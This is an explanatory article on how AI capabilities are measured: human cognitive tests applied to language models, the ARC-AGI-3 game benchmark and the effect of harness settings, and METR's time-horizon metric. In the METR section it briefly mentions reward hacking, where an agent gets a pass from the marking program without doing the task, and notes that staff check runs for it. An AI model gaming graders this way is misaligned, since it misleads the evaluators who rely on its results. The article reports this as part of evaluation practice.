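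Repeating a list of digits, for example, tests how much a person can hold in attention. A model still has the digits in its input when it answers, so the same perfect answer may reflect a quite different ability. Aguilera Briones notes that standardising a human test makes the procedure repeatable but doesn't establish that the test measures the same thing in a machine. Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, goes further and calls the use of CHC tests on language models a category error. Reddy's evidence is too inconsistent to support this, since the abstract describes accuracy on knowledge questions first as close to zero and then as 100%.

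Hendrycks and colleagues concede part of the objection. They write that tests of on-the-spot reasoning strongly predict people's performance on other mental tasks, but that this "does not necessarily hold for AI systems". They give the ten domains equal weight for that reason, and they treat Raven's matrices as a measure of abstract reasoning, not of overall intelligence. This is a reasonable justification for the weights, but it doesn't show that the small tasks within a domain represent the domain, for example that two good exam results indicate a general grasp of science.

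Several researchers have looked for a general factor in models directly, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. An early study of 29 models found an average correlation of 0.56 between scores on different tasks, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found that a single factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts it at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation.

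Abilities do correlate across models, apparently more strongly than across people, so the simplest form of the objection is wrong for the benchmarks in these studies. Some of the correlation comes from mixing old and new models, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer removed the effect of release date and still found a general factor that accounted for 77% of the variation. Shared training data could explain part of the remaining correlation. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term general "achievement" to "intelligence" because the pattern looked more like acquired knowledge than skill with new problems. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which uses the same technique, describes the analogy with human test-takers as mathematical rather than cognitive.

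Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. Its share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 and 64% for those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. The second figure is weak evidence because it rests on four models. After subtracting the general factor, Krakauer also found that seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative. This would suggest trade-offs between skills, but much of it is an effect of the subtraction. When five tests contribute almost equally to a factor, the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. That alone pushes the average correlation towards −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

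A strong general factor is compatible with a jagged profile. A correlation shows whether the models that do better on one test also do better on another, and it doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Every model could be excellent at mathematics and poor at mental rotation, and the two could still be perfectly correlated. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, so there is no variation from which to calculate a correlation. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. They can't show whether a model that improves at these will also improve at remembering, hearing or reacting quickly, which are among the domains where GPT-5 lost most of its points.

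### Newer models

The paper and the project's website give scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for any 2026 model, so the 57% describes a model from 2025. In September 2026, AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with a long list of proposed tests of general intelligence and noted that nobody had directly evaluated it on some of the proposed dimensions. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3 would probably add very little to its score on this scheme, because Hendrycks and colleagues relate that benchmark to their test of adaptation, which is worth only 1 point. In that test, a model must notice that the rule for sorting cards has changed and find the new one.

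## How the surrounding software changed scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, treats adaptation to new rules as the core of general intelligence, while Hendrycks and colleagues give it little weight. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill people can, just as efficiently. This definition concerns how little experience a system needs to learn something new, so existing knowledge doesn't count.

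The foundation's first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), consist of static puzzles. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Models became good at these puzzles by late 2025, and the foundation came to suspect that the models' training data covered them too well. The technical report on the third benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a check in which Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own number codes for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the codes.

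ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games that don't explain their controls or what counts as winning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and on each turn can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. In one game, a key rotates a container, another dips it in paint, and the player has to reproduce a small target picture shown in the corner. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't matter. The games avoid letters, numbers and familiar symbols. Each game has several levels, of which the first is an easy introduction and later ones combine the rules in harder ways.

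ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models and keeps another 55 for a competition. All of them are small puzzle games with fixed rules, so even a perfect score is evidence about only one kind of learning, while the definition of AGI covers any skill.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco to find out how efficiently people learn the games. In 90-minute sessions, they had one attempt at each game and earned a small bonus for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level.

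ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can. The figures for the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 342 attempts, and people solved the whole game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

For each level, the baseline is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. ARC Prize first used the second-best player's move count, then switched to the median because one lucky run could set an unfair standard. The baseline excludes people who got stuck, so matching it on every level means doing better than the average tester. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

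### Scoring by number of moves

The score is called relative human action efficiency. Suppose the baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ moves and the AI takes $a_l$. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains it, the score for a completed level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right),$$

and an unfinished level scores zero. (The technical report's equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text also gives 115% as the maximum.) Later levels count for more. If a game has $n$ levels and the AI completes the first $k$, the game score is

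$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

The first term prevents very fast play on early levels from making up for unfinished later ones. The final score is the average over all games.

Take a game with three levels and a baseline of 10 moves on each. An AI finishes level 1 in 10 moves and level 2 in 20, but never finishes level 3. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0, so its game score is

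$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0}{1+2+3} = 25\%.$$

An AI that finished all three levels but took 20 moves on each would also score 25%. A low score can therefore come from getting stuck or from taking too many moves.

Only moves in the game count toward the score, so a model can produce any amount of reasoning before a move without losing points, although ARC Prize reports the cost separately. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. This limit makes little difference to the score, because finishing the level at that point would earn only 4%.

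### OpenAI's July 2026 experiment

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model on the official leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The low score was strange because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing problem in graph theory and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company investigated the score.

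The researchers looked at Sol's attempts and saw that it reasoned for a long time before each move and made little progress. They then examined the harness and found two likely causes.

The software surrounding the model, called the harness, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. A model like Sol works through a problem at length before it produces a visible reply, and the harness kept only the reply. On the next turn, Sol received its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans and insights behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time.

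The other cause was that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold only about 40 frames, while a game can run to hundreds of moves. Sol was losing its early observations as well as its reasoning.

OpenAI then ran Sol through its Responses API, the interface it recommends to developers, with two settings turned on. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning available on later turns, and compaction summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% in the official harness to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It reasoned less before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading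 model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI didn't publish a score with only one setting on, so it isn't clear how much each setting contributed. The company also had a reason to look for faults in the test, since its model had done badly on it. But the mechanism is plausible, and ARC Prize found an even larger difference between harnesses when it tested OpenAI's next model itself.

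The experiment also casts doubt on some earlier explanations of low scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces to find out why the two models scored below 1%. It concluded that GPT-5.5 could not turn its observations into a firm theory of the game. In a game based on mirrored movement, for example, the model identified the mirror effect but kept going back to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. A model that loses its reasoning after every move could easily behave this way even if it could settle on a theory. The harness probably wasn't the whole explanation, since Sol still failed to finish many levels efficiently with both settings on.

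### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize published results for it in two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It carries forward the model's visible replies, so the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the developer designed for its model, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

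The table gives the scores and costs that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports for the semi-private games. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
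| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. This is probably because more effort lets the model reason longer about the current move but doesn't restore what it worked out fifty moves ago. In these games, a player who discovers what a key does needs to remember it from then on.

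Retained reasoning can't explain the whole difference, though. At the "none" setting, Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to retain, yet it scored 61 points higher in the adapter. Most of that gap presumably comes from compaction and other differences in how the two harnesses handle the history. ARC Prize hasn't published runs that separate these effects.

Effort made much more difference in the Standard harness, probably because better reasoning produced better notes. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. The model invented a shorthand, a bit like algebra, in which one line could record the positions of several moving parts or a plan for changing them. So a score in the Standard harness partly measures how well a model takes notes.

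The Standard scores don't rise steadily with effort. "None" scored 18 points higher than "low", and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so small differences, such as the one between "high" and "max" in the adapter, may be due to chance, though a gap of 36 points is much less likely to be. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which compares harnesses on the public games, averages over repeated runs and still warns that a difference in means doesn't by itself establish statistical significance.

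The adapter was also cheaper at every level of effort. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took just over a quarter of the time. Astra was as efficient as a person in moves, but the run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even when they won. It now thinks that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have learned how a game works.

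### Comparing 99.9% with 7.8%

After the launch, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made the same mistake. Sol scored 7.8% in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

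The available scores allow a rough estimate of how much the model and the harness each contributed:

| Model | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (semi-private), 13.3% (public) | 38.3% (public) |
| GPT-6 Astra, max effort | 62.7% (semi-private) | 98.6% (semi-private) |

Switching from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness adds about 55 points, and then switching to the adapter adds another 36. In the other order, the better harness adds 25 points on the public games, and switching to Astra then adds about 60. Astra accounts for more of the rise either way. The Next Web's headline is too strong, because a similar harness had raised Sol's score only to 38.3%.

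The estimate is rough because two of the scores come from different games, and it isn't clear which set is harder. The technical report describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones. In its current testing policy, however, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and expects models to score higher on the semi-private set. In the official harness, Sol scored lower on the semi-private set than on the public games.

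The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has the same problem. It compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but these scores don't establish which model was better, because Sol's came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize had also tested Opus 5 only at high effort, because time was short.

ARC Prize's *Results* makes such mistakes easy because it lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in one column without naming the harness for either. By 20 November 2026, the same column had 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Every model had scored below 1% in March, but eight months later the benchmark was close to saturated, at least for the strongest models in favourable harnesses.

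### A shared harness or the developer's own

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare models. Every model gets the same interface and brief instructions, so a company can't improve its score by building better software around a weak model. The foundation also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down.

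OpenAI argues that its own settings match how people use its models. It trains them to reason privately and keep that reasoning as the conversation continues, and it deploys them that way in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. A harness that discards the reasoning tests the model under conditions it wasn't trained for. Using the same interface for every model may therefore put some at a greater disadvantage than others. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features already available in Claude's.

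The human baseline gives OpenAI's side some further support. ARC Prize tries to give people and machines the same conditions, and its testers had no notepad and no way to run code. But they did remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, which a model can't do if the harness deletes its reasoning. However, compaction is a workaround of the kind that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, because the summary is stored in the conversation and the model itself learns nothing lasting.

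A developer choosing a model for a product will mostly care about the Provider Adapter score, since any paying customer can use the same features. The Standard score is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a model can manage its own memory through visible notes. ARC Prize now reports both. The Decoder reports that Chollet, responding to OpenAI's results, said that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept it if the settings and costs were clear.

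### Memory, tools and hints

A harness can do much more than preserve a model's memory. Chollet excludes harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. Retained reasoning and compaction clearly qualify because they contain no information about the games.

ARC Prize itself released a program with no intelligence that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made. Written hints are a less obvious case. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an open-source project in which agents learn from one another's attempts. The small model Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. This is a useful result about sharing knowledge between agents, but a player with a manual no longer has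 to discover the rules, which is what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test.

Tools for writing and running code are harder to classify. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on the public games with a harness that let it search a log of past moves, edit files and run scripts. The model wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games. Programmers use these tools every day, and the harness contained no solutions. But its developers adapted it from PRO-LONG, a research harness whose makers had helped ARC Prize with early testing of the benchmark, so it isn't entirely independent of the test. Opus 5's official score of 30.2% came from a different set of games, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 70-point difference. Nvidia also built a harness in which Opus 5 completed every level.

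ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG. For a maze game with guards and patrols, the model wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize keeps such results separate and describes them as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers couldn't run code.

ARC Prize argues that a harness that works on some games often doesn't help on others. It hired researchers to build harnesses with three public games in mind, then tested them on the whole public set, most of which the researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University that let Claude Opus 4.6 run code to search its history raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with and without the harness. Neither game was among the three, so the harness carried over to one new game but not the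 other. *ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless takes these results as clear evidence that specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. Opus 5's later results suggest that simple tools can help across many games if the model is strong enough to use them.

Most of this evidence comes from the 25 public games because, as *Schema* (2026) notes, outside researchers generally can't access the others. Anyone building a harness can study the public games first and may tailor the design to them without meaning to. For this reason, ARC Prize does not treat public scores as a measure of progress towards AGI. Some harnesses are more plausibly general because they were first developed for other tasks. In *Continual Harness*, Karten describes one that its developers had already used on Pokémon games. It lets a model store memories, write reusable skills, start helper agents and revise its own prompt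 during play.

### Where the model ends

The March 2026 scores were poor evidence that models couldn't learn such games. The technical report gives Opus 4.6 an official score of 0.5%, but also a score of 97.1% on a single game with the Duke harness. OpenAI says it had previously traced surprisingly low scores on another public benchmark to a generic harness that dropped the model's reasoning. Understating a model's ability in this way, known as under-elicitation, is most serious when people take a low score as reassurance that the model can't do something dangerous.

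A simpler harness still doesn't completely isolate the model. ARC Prize originally said that its official leaderboard used no harness, but its software still had to send frames, carry replies forward and drop old messages. Even the way a lost level is restarted can affect the score. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), the harness normally restarts the level for the agent, and each restart counts as a move.

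The boundary between model and harness also shifts over time. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through a problem in steps, began as a technique that outside researchers used with existing models. OpenAI later built it into o1, which it sold as a single model. ARC Prize expects companies to put the best general ideas from today's harnesses behind their own interfaces in the same way. Its Standard harness gives models no tools, but a company could already be running tools on its own servers, and ARC Prize would see only the reply.

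## METR's measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests AI agents on tasks closer to paid work than the games of ARC-AGI-3. It rates each task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's horizon as 4 minutes. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra's was reportedly about a working week.

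METR introduced the measure in March 2025. Its announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, explains that METR chose task length because agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but to struggle with stringing many together. A length in hours is also easier to picture than a percentage on an unfamiliar test, and it has no built-in maximum, though METR has to keep finding longer tasks.

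### Timing the people

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, describes a suite of 228 tasks that take a person from about a second to at most 30 hours. A short task might be looking up a fact, while longer ones include writing a function or training a classifier. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A program marks each result as a pass or a fail.

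METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. It pays them \$50 to \$100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for finishing fastest, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). About four people typically attempt each task. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people finish in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid human times, often because too few people succeeded.

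A task has to be a single piece of work that is hard to split up. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix exposes a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones would understand.

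### Running the agents

METR tests each new model on a small set of practice tasks and picks a harness that suits it. This approach is closer to ARC Prize's Provider Adapter than to its Standard harness. The agent then attempts each task in the main set six or eight times, within time and token limits. METR's staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a pass from the marking program without doing the task as intended.

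The choice of testing software had a modest effect in the one comparison METR published. When METR switched from its own software to a system built by the UK AI Security Institute, the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Both changes were well within the margins of error.

METR then fits a curve to each agent's results. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success is

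$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

This is a logistic curve, an S-shape, when plotted against the logarithm of $t$. The parameter $h$ is the 50% horizon, since $t = h$ gives $p = 1/2$. The slope $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. Solving the equation for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

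$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

### Claude Opus 4.6 at 50%, 80% and 99%

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours for 50% success and about one hour for 80%. In March 2026 it corrected an error in the fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Alexander Barry, 2026) gives the new 50% figure as 11 hours 59 minutes. The new 80% figure was about 1 hour 10 minutes.

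These two numbers determine the whole curve. At 80%, the term $1/p - 1$ equals 1/4, so with times in minutes

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(h/t_{80})} = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(719/70)} \approx 0.595.$$

At 99%, $1/p - 1$ equals 1/99, and

$$t_{99} = 719 \times \left(\frac{1}{99}\right)^{1/0.595} \approx 0.32 \text{ minutes}.$$

| Required success rate | Opus 4.6's horizon on this curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
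| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

The last row is calculated rather than measured. The same calculation with the figures from before the correction gives about 7 seconds. Barry also refitted the curve after changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, which would put the 99% horizon at around four minutes. So the 99% figure depends heavily on a few failures at very easy tasks, and faults in the tasks may have caused some of those failures.

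METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one properly would take many more tasks. Those tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people completing them. METR expects the true horizon at high success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons.

The 80% figure isn't a fully separate measurement either. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) notes that a curve with two parameters can't fit the easy and hard ends of the range separately, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can get a shallower curve and a *lower* 80% horizon. Barry's altered data shows the reverse effect, in which a hypothetical Opus 4.6 that never failed a short task was strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

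A different idea of why agents fail would give a different curve. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple mechanism in which a task has $n$ independent steps, the agent gets each one wrong with a small probability $\epsilon$, and any mistake is fatal. The chance of success is $(1-\epsilon)^n$, so the longest task it can do with success rate $q$ has about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/q)}{\epsilon}$$

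steps. If the error rate halves, the horizon doubles. This could explain why small, steady improvements in accuracy show up as exponential growth in time horizons.

The mechanism also predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. *BRIDGE* (2026), which infers the length of tasks from how models perform on them, found horizons of about 2 hours at 50% and 40 minutes at 80%, almost exactly that ratio. For Opus 4.6 in METR's data, the ratio is closer to a tenth. Either the agent fails at easy tasks more often than the mechanism predicts, or tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant error rate would imply a 99% horizon of about ten minutes instead of 19 seconds.

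Each point on the curve compares different tasks, so the curve does not directly show how an agent gradually goes wrong during a long task. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), the curve describes progress through a single task only if the start of a long task resembles a complete short one, and this assumption failed in a controlled test.

### What a two-hour horizon doesn't mean

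A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours. The most common misreading is that the agent can work alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have fewer things to look up. An agent could also run for a whole day without finishing its task. The tests do involve autonomy, since the agent gets no help during a run, but the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete.

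The measure also doesn't cover all intellectual work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a two-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of minutes in one field and days in another. In some fields the measure may hardly work. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which human time was a poor predictor of success at understanding videos, and a later study by another group that found the same across a broad range of economic tasks.

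Even within software, METR compares models with people new to the project. Its testers get a self-contained task and no background, as a new hire or freelancer might. An employee who has worked on the same code for years could do many of these tasks faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do a day of that employee's work. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and working toward results that no program can score, and METR found that agents do worse when tasks are messy or when people judge the work as a whole.

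Even near its 50% horizon, an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon, then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A user therefore gains less by trying again than if every task were a coin toss. Three coin tosses would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's split, and assuming that the mixed tasks succeed half the time, the figure is 62.5%, because no number of attempts helps with the third of tasks it always fails. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task all passed or all failed, whereas a standard fit, which treats each attempt as independent,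 would predict about 60%. The time a task takes humans evidently leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular model.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that horizons based on a fixed success rate probably understate progress towards human-level performance, because they demand the same reliability at every task length, even though people also fail at long tasks. The alternative is to find the length at which a model stops doing better than people, but the post acknowledges that this needs much better data on human failures than METR has. Without such data, the method can give implausible results, such as a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years.

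### The trend up to November 2026

In March 2025, METR reported that the longest horizon among leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth since then has been faster. The January 2026 suite also changed the estimates, as METR showed by comparing it with the old one:

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite (170 tasks) | Doubling time, new suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
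| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using old results for the earliest models) |
| since 2023 | 165 days (95% interval 129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimates for individual models changed more than the trend did. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell 57%. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without a rigid selection rule.

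The new suite soon proved too easy. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so a strong model had few chances to fail, and there was little data to constrain the fitted curve for long tasks.

METR responded on 20 November 2026 with a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite, TH2, adds tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones. It also includes open-ended tasks that require judgment, on which models did worse, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that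 recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means a tenfold increase each year. The two figures fit the older data reasonably well. Opus 4.6, a leading model, had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Growth at that rate would give about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. The earlier pace would have given a much lower figure. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, notes that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

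The working week is a rough figure. METR calculates its margins of error by redrawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data and refitting the curve each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 5 hours 20 minutes on the January suite, with a 95% interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. On the older suite, the top of the interval for the same model was 21 hours. Longer tasks should narrow the interval for a model like Astra, but the estimate of a week could easily be off by a factor of two.

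Projecting the trend forward is even riskier. METR defends the exponential on the grounds that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that shoots up to infinity at a fixed date), and that horizons show no sign of levelling off. But Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four reasonable trend models to the January 2026 data and found that they described the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The November update adds several doublings to the record but doesn't settle which model is right.

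### How well METR knows the human times

The scale's accuracy depends on the human times behind it, which are least reliable for long tasks, where they now matter most. The January suite has 31 tasks listed as taking eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest.

Barry checked how much error this introduces. About 80% of individual timed attempts were within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. So a task listed at 12 hours could take three. Even if the errors are random, the tasks listed as longest will include a disproportionate number of overestimates. A strong model that passes them is credited with completing longer tasks than it did.

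Barry used simulations to estimate the size of this effect. Adding noise to the task lengths increased Opus 4.6's horizon on average, and extrapolating back to zero noise suggested a true value of about 7 hours 38 minutes rather than 12 hours. The method is very uncertain, and Barry couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A simpler check, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, reduced recent horizons by only 10 to 15%, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't be producing the long horizons on their own.

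Two other sources of error make tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. METR counts only the people who succeeded, who may be the fastest, and it pays them extra for speed. But the testers lack the background an employee would have, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert at work.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, which widened the margins of error on the horizons by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, since a task that half the people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

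The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, because if every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth between models stays the same. Only errors that vary with task length would change the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to better people, which METR's public data can't rule out. If so, the long, hard tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the growth rate would be wrong too.

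### The shape of the curve

The error that METR corrected in March 2026 came from regularisation, a common technique that penalises extreme parameter values when fitting a statistical model. METR's code penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong AI model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the 50% horizon was too long. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised their 80% horizons.

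That error is small compared with the margins of error, but it led Barry to test how much other defensible choices matter. He tried about ten curves and fitting methods on Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two, with most alternatives lowering the 50% horizon and raising the 80% horizon. Barry concludes that the selection of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that METR has made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done so well on a handful of machine-learning research tasks.

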